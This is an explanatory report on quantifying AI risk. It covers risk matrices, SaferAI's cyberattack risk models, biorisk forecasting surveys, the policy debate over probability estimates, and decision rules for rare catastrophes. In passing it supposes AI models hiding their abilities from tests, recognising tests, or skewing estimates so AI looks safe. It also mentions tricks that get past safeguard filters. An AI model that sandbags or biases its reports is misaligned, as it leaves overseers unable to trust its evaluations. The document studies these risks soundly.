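Assessors can fix much of this and keep the chart by using logarithmic scales that extend far enough to separate a hundred deaths from a million, and by adding levels instead of multiplying them. If every band spans a factor of ten, two risks whose totals differ by one level may still be in the wrong order, as in the example with 90 and 11 deaths, but the lower-ranked risk will be less than ten times as large as the other. Risks whose totals differ by two levels are always in the right order. Plotting each risk at its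 estimated value, without bands, removes the remaining reversals if the estimates are right.

They can also show ranges and list the worst cases separately. An assessment of one model might then look like this, with invented figures:

| Harm | Probability each year | Likely deaths | Expected deaths a year | Worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice on drug doses | Near 1 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 20 | 50 |
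| Attack on a hospital network | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 0.1 to 10 | 500 |
| Engineered virus | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 0.01 to 1,000 | 100 million |

The ranges in the table overlap, so it does not produce a single ranking, whereas a conventional matrix would have forced one. The developer can still see that drug advice needs attention now, because it is almost certainly killing people, and that better evidence about the virus could change its priorities more than better evidence about anything else. The last column shows that the virus could cause 100 million deaths, which the expected figures do not show.

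## Estimating how likely a harm is

When a harm is common, assessors can estimate its likelihood by counting cases, such as the instances of dangerous drug advice that monitors find after a model's release. They cannot do this for an epidemic that someone caused with the help of AI, because there has never been one. Instead, they break such an event into smaller steps, estimate the likelihood of each step and combine the results. Some steps will have happened before and left records. For the others, assessors question specialists in a structured way, a method known as expert elicitation.

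### SaferAI's method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step version of this approach, developed at SaferAI with cyberattacks as the test case. Its main example is a ransomware attack on a small company by a criminal group in the middle of a five-level scale of attackers, which runs from amateurs to the most capable states.

They started by choosing scenarios, each made up of an attacker, a target and a method. Their categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they kept scenarios that were plausible and likely to change if attackers had AI. Most of these were also common in past attacks.

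Next they turn each scenario into a chain with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. They split the chance of success into further steps, such as getting into the network and gaining administrator privileges. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI models, but each split leaves out some routes that an expert would have allowed for if asked a broader question.

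The third step is to fill in baseline values for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. The team used past incidents and crime statistics, and had a specialist review each scenario. The records are often sparse. For example, the team estimated a 50% chance that the ransomware group runs its code on the victim's machines, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak.

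To check the review process, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. For example, they raised that 50% to 85% and lowered another from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, he knew that some values might be false, and the changes were large. An expert who notices that 85% is too high may be unable to tell whether 50% is better than 40%.

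In the fourth step, the team picked tests that indicate how much an AI model could help with an attack. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model can trick a company's staff, so the experts had to guess at that part of an attack from the model's skill at other tasks.

Experts then estimate how AI affects each factor. They are asked how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to succeed at a given step if a given puzzle were the hardest the model could reliably solve. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group discusses the answers, and then each expert privately revises their own.

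Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. A computer draws one value for each factor from an expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible losses, so the assessor can say, for instance, that there is a 10% chance of expected losses above $1 billion a year. The spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average loss but not how much losses vary from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues therefore expect their method to underestimate harms with rare, enormous outcomes, and advise modelling those harms separately.

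### How small gains multiply

An invented chain shows what happens when AI helps a little at every point:

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Chance of then gaining control | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Chance of then escaping notice | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Chance of then finishing the attack | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
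| Damage per success | $5 million | $6 million | × 1.2 |
| **Expected damage a year** | **$20 million** | **$97 million** | **× 4.9** |

Without AI, an attempt succeeds 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5), which gives four successes a year. With AI, 5.4% of attempts succeed, and there are about sixteen successes a year. No factor rises by more than half, but the damage nearly quintuples. An evaluator who tested each step separately could correctly report that AI helps modestly at each one and still miss the size of the total effect.

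When one step in such a chain becomes more likely to succeed, the expected damage grows by the same ratio. Raising a step's chance of success from 90% to 94% increases the damage by only about 4%, while raising it from 1% to 5% multiplies the damage by five. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, suggests using risk models to find the bottlenecks, the steps where attackers rarely succeed without AI. Developers can then concentrate their tests and safeguards on those steps.

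Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose each of the six factors in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. If they are all in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of 64.

### When the steps are linked

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability takes account of what has already happened. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at every step is 50%. An assessor who treats the steps as independent gets:

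0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6%

The true figure is the average of the two groups:

½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ = 33%

The assessor's estimate is too low by a factor of five, because anyone who gets through the first step is probably skilled and will probably get through the rest. AI can also link the steps, because a model that is good at writing malicious code is likely to be good at hiding it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume factors are independent and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Modelling the links between factors is laborious because the number of pairs that might be linked grows faster than the number of factors. Five factors form ten pairs, and ten factors form 45.

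SaferAI partly addresses the problem by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, the right answers would be about 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%. Few people would probably adjust their estimates that far. The computer also draws all its values from one expert at a time, because someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others.

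Murray and colleagues leave other links out of their risk model. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably attempt them, but the risk model does not connect the two. In the invented chain, 600 attempts instead of 300 would double the damage again. Murray and colleagues also assume that the test scores are right. If an AI model hid its ability, or testers failed to draw it out, every estimate based on those scores would be too low. They expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if the risk model included it.

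Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. An attacker with two routes, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds 75% of the time if the routes are independent, but only 50% if the same defence blocks both. With safeguards, the assumption again makes the risk look too low. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1% if they were independent, but as many as 10% if the same trick gets past both.

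### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It compared the baseline with AI that matched the best scores on the two tests as of autumn 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in them. In both cases it assumed that attackers had bypassed all the safeguards.

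In seven of the nine scenarios, the 2025 level of AI raised the expected yearly losses, and the stronger model raised them significantly further. The increase at the 2025 level was largest for amateur phishing. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly brought in more attackers, improved their chances of success, or increased the damage.

The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The stated reason is partly plausible, since a clumsy AI tool could slow down an expert team. But part of the fall seems to come from the method. The baseline ranges included a few very high values, which pulled up the average. The new ranges were often narrower and left those values out, so the average dropped even where nobody had given a reason to expect less harm.

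Those narrower ranges came from a language model, because too few human experts were available to cover every scenario. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed worked only on the ransomware attack on a small company, which required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

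In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

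A second study, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), found a similar split. Its panels of simulated experts matched the human medians well on probabilities but not on counts. The gap also depended on which model played the experts. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted greater uplift from strong AI than GPT-5.1 did. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems supplying the estimates are of the same kind as the ones being assessed. A model with reason to make AI look safe could skew its estimates that way.

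Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Most of the numbers come from simulated experts, who gave much lower totals than people did in the one direct comparison. The 2025 figures are also out of date, because attackers can now use considerably stronger models. The broad finding, that AI increases several factors at once and that the increases multiply, is more believable because it does not depend on any one estimate.

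### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

For decades, engineers have estimated the probability of an accident from the chains of events that could cause it, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of two of its techniques, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree traces a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and maps what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works.

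Estimating the likelihood of harm works best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail and test its parts separately. A pump, for example, has a known failure rate and does not adapt to safeguards. There is no complete list of the ways general-purpose AI can fail, and both attackers and misaligned models may adapt to defences. Even nuclear regulators need expert judgement for some of their estimates, so relying on it does not by itself disqualify a risk model, but AI estimates rely on it more heavily.

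*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) sets out a method that Ziosi and colleagues describe as an adaptation of established practice in nuclear power and aviation. It starts from the AI system, whereas SaferAI's method starts from a particular attack. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could follow and trace the routes between the two in both directions. They then assign each harm to a likelihood band spanning orders of magnitude, and combine this with a severity level on a ten-level matrix.

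For the likelihood they suggest multiplying three probabilities:

chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it if it exists × chance that harm follows if they do

If these were 50%, 10% and 2%, multiplying them would give 0.1%. Three questions are quicker to answer than the dozen or more in a SaferAI chain, but the second and third each cover a lot. For example, an expert who answers "2%" to the third has implicitly estimated every step between the misuse and the harm.

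The two methods have opposite weaknesses. SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out most of the ways AI could help a hacker, so their sum is closer to a minimum than a total. The other method is much broader, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and its bands can rank risks in the wrong order, as any risk matrix can. A developer could sensibly use the broad method to find the few harms that might be very large or very likely, then build detailed chains for those.

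### Forecasting an engineered epidemic

Attacks with biological weapons are harder to model than ransomware attacks because there have been so few of them. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an AI model's test results to estimate how much the model would raise the chance of an epidemic. Another approach is to ask a large group of people to estimate the chance of an epidemic directly, and then ask how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities.

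Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, did this for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. They questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of whom had doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The experts' median answers were:

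| Assumption | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the effect of AI. If such an event kills at least 100,000 people, raising its annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

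The 0.4% estimate in the last row depends on three safeguards: a ban on releasing the weights of leading models, protection against tricks that defeat a model's refusals, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By this estimate, they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The figure therefore doesn't apply if anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. It is also an opinion about how well the safeguards would work, which nobody has measured at that scale.

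Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats. Read literally, the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5%, so the 0.3% estimate was out of date by the time it was published.

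A later survey casts doubt on that reading. In Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices tried to carry out the steps of making a virus. They also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the virology test that was expected to raise it to 1.5%. The later survey also defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, which should have pushed the figure up. The two surveys mostly sampled different people, so nobody need have changed their mind, but the comparison suggests that people are poor at predicting how much a future discovery will alter their estimates.

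This group also overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory:

| Novices completing all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters, who now knew the results, answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

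A small revision was reasonable, because most of the 0.3% may have come from sources other than novices using AI. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others.

Forecasters in the first study underestimated how fast AI would improve on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much it would help with lab work. Since people can be wrong in different directions about test scores, practical help and actual attacks, a developer does better to ask about each separately. Raising or lowering every expert estimate would not correct for these errors.

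The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed markedly after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Some of the narrowing came from learning from the evidence, but people also tend to move towards a group's opinion whether or not it is right.

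### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

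In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of AI experts' estimates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

A good track record gives almost no reason to trust a forecaster's estimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. On a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who always inflates one-in-a-million risks to 1% could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that actual estimates of AI risk are inflated, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks.

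Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ratings contain the same guesses in a form that is harder to check. When Anthropic rates a risk as "low", someone has judged how probable it is. Rejecting a safeguard also implies a probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. Judged by expected loss, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the yearly chance of the disaster is below 1 in 10,000.

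Numbers also help people see where they disagree, which is why Murray and colleagues publish their estimates despite the uncertainty. If two experts estimate each step in the same chain, they may find that they agree about the technical steps and differ only on how many people would try. They can then look for evidence on that question.

Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive about extinction, because an average of unexplained guesses that differ a hundredfold is a weak basis for a costly law. But their argument is weaker when more of the estimate rests on records. Ransomware attacks have victims, payments and police reports, so people will notice some of the errors in a model of them. The epidemic forecasts fall in between, with some evidence about laboratory skill and very little about intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones and do not object to companies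 using risk forecasts privately.

The dispute is also about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, because they think those who want restrictions must justify their figures. Someone who believes a developer should first show that its product is safe would instead ask the developer to justify a low figure, and unreliable numbers would make that difficult too.

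Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts can ask experts to express their uncertainty in ways other than a single probability. An estimate meant for policy should at least come with its range and the reasons behind it. Many decisions need only a ranking of the options, which is often more reliable than the numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different totals for yearly damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both.

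### What would count as calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody will have for catastrophes. Ten years without a human-caused epidemic, for example, would barely help anyone decide whether the yearly chance of one is 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of getting through those ten years without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher.

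Agreement between estimates does not show that they are well calibrated either. When simulated experts match human ones, or two risk models give the same total, both may share an error. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much the result changes when the inputs change, which shows which estimates affect the result but not whether they are right.

The probability of each step in a chain is easier to check than the final probability. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success may consist of five steps that each succeed about 25% of the time, and about fifty observed attempts are usually enough to tell whether a step succeeds 30% or 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for studies of human uplift before the results are known, as the forecasters did for the laboratory trial. They also look for predictions that everyday data could refute. One of their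 models implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect that security companies could see an increase that large.

Such checks can still mislead. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and losses stay flat, the model may be wrong, defenders may have improved, or criminals may not yet be using the best AI. The comparison with a world without AI will also get harder as more attackers use AI without leaving a trace. Even if the estimate for every step is accurate, the total will be too low if attackers find a route that the risk model doesn't include.

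## Very large harms with very small or unknown probabilities

Suppose a developer is comparing two models. The hospital model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a fault that kills 100 patients. The virology model has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 100 million people. Both cause ten expected deaths a year:

Hospital model: 1/10 × 100 = 10
Virology model: 1/10,000,000 × 100,000,000 = 10

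Under the expected-harm rule, the developer should be indifferent between the virology model and the hospital model. One argument for this is that a death in an epidemic is no worse for the victim than a death in hospital. Some people would even prefer the virology model, because it will almost certainly never kill anyone, while the hospital model has a 65% chance of killing at least 100 people within a decade.

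There are stronger reasons to worry more about the virology model. An epidemic that killed about 1% of the world's population would overwhelm hospitals and governments, which would lead to further deaths. It would not kill everyone by itself, but it might make a wider collapse more likely. If a catastrophe did kill everyone, all future generations would be lost too, and some philosophers think that would be the greatest loss of all. Risk aversion is a weaker reason. A risk-averse developer would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst outcome, as people do when they buy insurance. That is easy to justify for money, because each further dollar lost hurts more, but it is harder to justify for deaths, because the last victim's life is worth as much as the first's.

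The developer is also much less likely to discover a mistake about the virology model. If its true risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, yet there would be a 99% chance of a century passing without an epidemic.

### When the estimate may be wrong

A risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability a decision-maker needs is:

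P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the report's own figure, and P(X | not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose the report gives a figure of 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is:

P(X) = 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000
≈ 1 in a million

The total is a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining that figure would barely change the total.

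Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed barely changes larger probabilities. Suppose the developer's arguments about the hospital and virology models each have a 1% chance of being flawed. If a flaw would mean the hospital model's risk is 50% instead of 10%, its expected deaths rise from 10 to 10.4. If a flaw would mean the virology model's risk is 1 in 10,000, its expected deaths rise from 10 to about 110, and the developer no longer has reason to be indifferent between the two models.

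Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. A flaw can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation:

- Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet.
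- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk review, which overlooked the contractor platforms, made the same kind of mistake as the Castle Bravo designers.

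The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One influential analysis estimated the risk from "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The estimate was less than 2 in a billion for each year of running a collider at Brookhaven. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

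The safety case for the collider was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, even though nobody could have observed a history in which the Earth had not survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than 1 in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held despite the flaw.

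Physicists were even more confident about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number. Ord and colleagues calculated that, even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure.

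This last figure is the weak point of the method, because the assessor has to set the argument aside and guess how likely the disaster would then be. If that guess were 1 in a billion in the worked example instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would stay at 1 in a billion. The assessor therefore has to defend the guess as carefully as the headline figure. This is somewhat easier for an engineered virus than for a black hole, because the assessor can start from past epidemics and laboratory experience.

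A second argument that a model is safe helps if it is independent of the first. But a developer's claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability and that it would not misuse one may both rest on the same kind of evidence. If that evidence comes from tests that the model recognised as tests, both claims could be wrong for the same reason.

### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

An assessor may also not know how large a catastrophe could be. The death tolls of wars and epidemics have a fat tail, so the worst can kill thousands of times as many people as a typical one. Human heights, by contrast, have a thin tail, where extreme values quickly become so rare that nobody needs to plan for them.

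Suppose accidents that kill 100 people have a yearly chance of 1 in 100. The expected deaths each year from accidents of different sizes depend on how quickly the larger ones become rarer:

| An accident ten times as large is... | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 times less likely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
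| 5 times less likely | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

If accidents become only five times less likely with each step up in size, an assessor who ignores anything above 10,000 deaths will miss nearly all the expected harm. The assessor may not be able to tell from records of small accidents which row is right.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave this problem its best-known form in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions, people today should give up an infinite amount to guarantee slightly higher consumption (roughly, standard of living) in the future.

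Nobody knows how widely future outcomes could vary. Suppose losses follow a bell curve, which has thin tails. If its standard deviation is 1, the chance of a loss above 6 is about 1 in a billion. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance is about 2.3%. Someone who gives the wider curve a 10% probability should therefore put the chance of such a loss at about 1 in 400. *Probing the Improbable* uses the same arithmetic, but here the possible error is in the width of the curve. Averaging over every possible width produces a fat tail, which no finite amount of data can make thin.

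Weitzman then uses a standard economic formula in which an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. As outcomes get worse, the value of the extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls, so its average value is infinite. He did not take the infinity literally, and made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption based on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. But the answer then depends heavily on that amount, which nobody knows.

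For climate change, Weitzman used a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that their imprecision made the extreme outcomes more important. His short list of comparable catastrophic risks included "runaway computer systems", though he felt that climate change was more critical. He worried less about asteroids because past collisions show how often they hit, and less about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already occurred in nature. Neither kind of evidence exists for AI systems more capable than any built so far.

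In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the formula implies the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. He also showed that the result is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Using data on economic collapses since 1950, he calculated that the theorem would need a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 4, while Weitzman had used 2. That evidence is useful for ordinary collapses, but Weitzman thought such limited experience could not reveal the worst cases.

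*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) reviewed criticisms of the dismal theorem and found the objection to its formula the most robust. Other reasonable formulas give finite answers even when the tail is fat, but economists using them have to decide openly how bad a catastrophe would be, which is partly an ethical question. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) tested the theorem on three climate models. Two did not support it, and the third did if the analysis gave enough weight to the distant future.

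Expected deaths from AI cannot be infinite if an assessor counts only people now alive, since there are about eight billion of them. Counting future generations raises the limit enormously, by an unknown amount. Nordhaus offers a practical check, using earthquakes as his example. A planner first works out how far to build from a fault while ignoring anything rarer than a once-in-100-years earthquake, then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. If the distance stops changing much, the planner can ignore still rarer events. A developer can do the same with safeguards. If each step requires much stricter safeguards, the decision depends on how the developer values the worst cases, which more calculation cannot determine.

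### Pascal's mugging

Anyone who takes tiny probabilities seriously risks the opposite mistake of giving them too much weight, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky named in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. The threat is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always name a bigger number. In Yudkowsky's notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and adding one arrow gives 3^^^3, a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high. The number grows much faster than the threat loses credibility, so the stranger can make the expected harm as large as he likes.

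Bostrom (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*. The mugger wants the philosopher Blaise Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life:

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

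In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal hands over his wallet because he cannot fault the mugger's arithmetic. The mugger had persuaded him to give the offer a probability above zero by reminding him that "we are all fallible". *Probing the Improbable* starts from the same premise, so a defender of its method needs some way to tell a serious warning from a mugging.

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, or that not dropping it will, and without a plausible mechanism for either, the two possibilities cancel out. An engineered virus is different because biologists can describe how it would spread, and refusing to help make one carries no matching danger. The answer is weaker when a real mechanism exists but is very unlikely to cause the harm. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger asks for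 a pint of beer and supports the request with realistic claims about how everyday actions might, with a tiny probability, affect humanity's future.

Another answer is to limit how much any outcome can count, or to treat very small probabilities as zero. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks worth making, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than once in 10²¹ times, and dies that night. Either approach would prevent this, but only by refusing a swap that looks worth making.

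Beckstead and Thomas prove that every rule for weighing tiny probabilities against enormous stakes has an unwelcome implication. A "reckless" rule gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. A "timid" rule at some point refuses a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. The only other possibility is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises for harms. Under a timid rule, an assessor might accept a vastly worse catastrophe to make its probability slightly lower. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) concludes that people can use the theory where it works and set it aside where it gives bad results. That is sensible advice for a person facing Pascal's mugger, but a company could too easily use it to set aside any result it disliked.

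Some people dismiss concern about AI catastrophes as a Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities are very far from tiny. This is true even of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for human extinction by 2100, though the reply will not convince anyone who distrusts such forecasts. But even a tiny probability makes a claim a mugging only if its sole support is that nobody can prove it is zero. A safeguard that lowered the chance of eight billion deaths by 1 in 10 million would save 800 lives in expectation, which is worth paying for if there is evidence for the reduction.

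### Choosing a rule

Suppose a developer can publish the weights of a biology model, host the model behind filters, or cancel it. Publishing would save 5,000 lives a year through new medicines, and hosting would save 4,000. Either could also help someone cause an epidemic that kills 100 million people, but hosting makes this ten times less likely. The table gives the expected number of lives saved in a year, minus expected deaths:

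| Yearly chance of an epidemic if published | Publish | Host | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | −95,000 | −6,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −5,000 | +3,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | +4,900 | +3,990 | 0 |

*Expected value* favours cancelling in the top row, hosting in the middle one and publishing in the bottom one, but it needs usable probabilities and a common unit. If the developer thinks the three rows equally likely, hosting is best, averaging +330 compared with −31,700 for publishing. The rule gives absurd results when someone can make up both the probability and the stakes, as the mugger does. Its defenders answer that the developer can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes this point about rough expert probabilities, which engineers and regulators have always had to use.

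Under *a cap on worst cases*, the developer rejects any option whose chance of catastrophe is above a fixed limit, then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value. Nuclear regulators use similar limits. If the limit is a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of killing a million people or more, the developer in the middle row cannot publish the model, so it hosts the model instead. To apply this rule, the developer needs an estimate good enough to tell whether an option exceeds the limit.

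A yearly risk cap of 1 in 50,000 has odd results. It forbids a model with a 1 in 49,000 risk of catastrophe however many lives the model would save, and allows one with a 1 in 51,000 risk whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone. A hundred developers could also each stay within the cap and together create a yearly risk of nearly 1 in 500. Defenders can reply that a company cannot get around a fixed cap by exaggerating its product's benefits. They can also set stricter caps for larger death tolls and divide a total allowed risk among developers.

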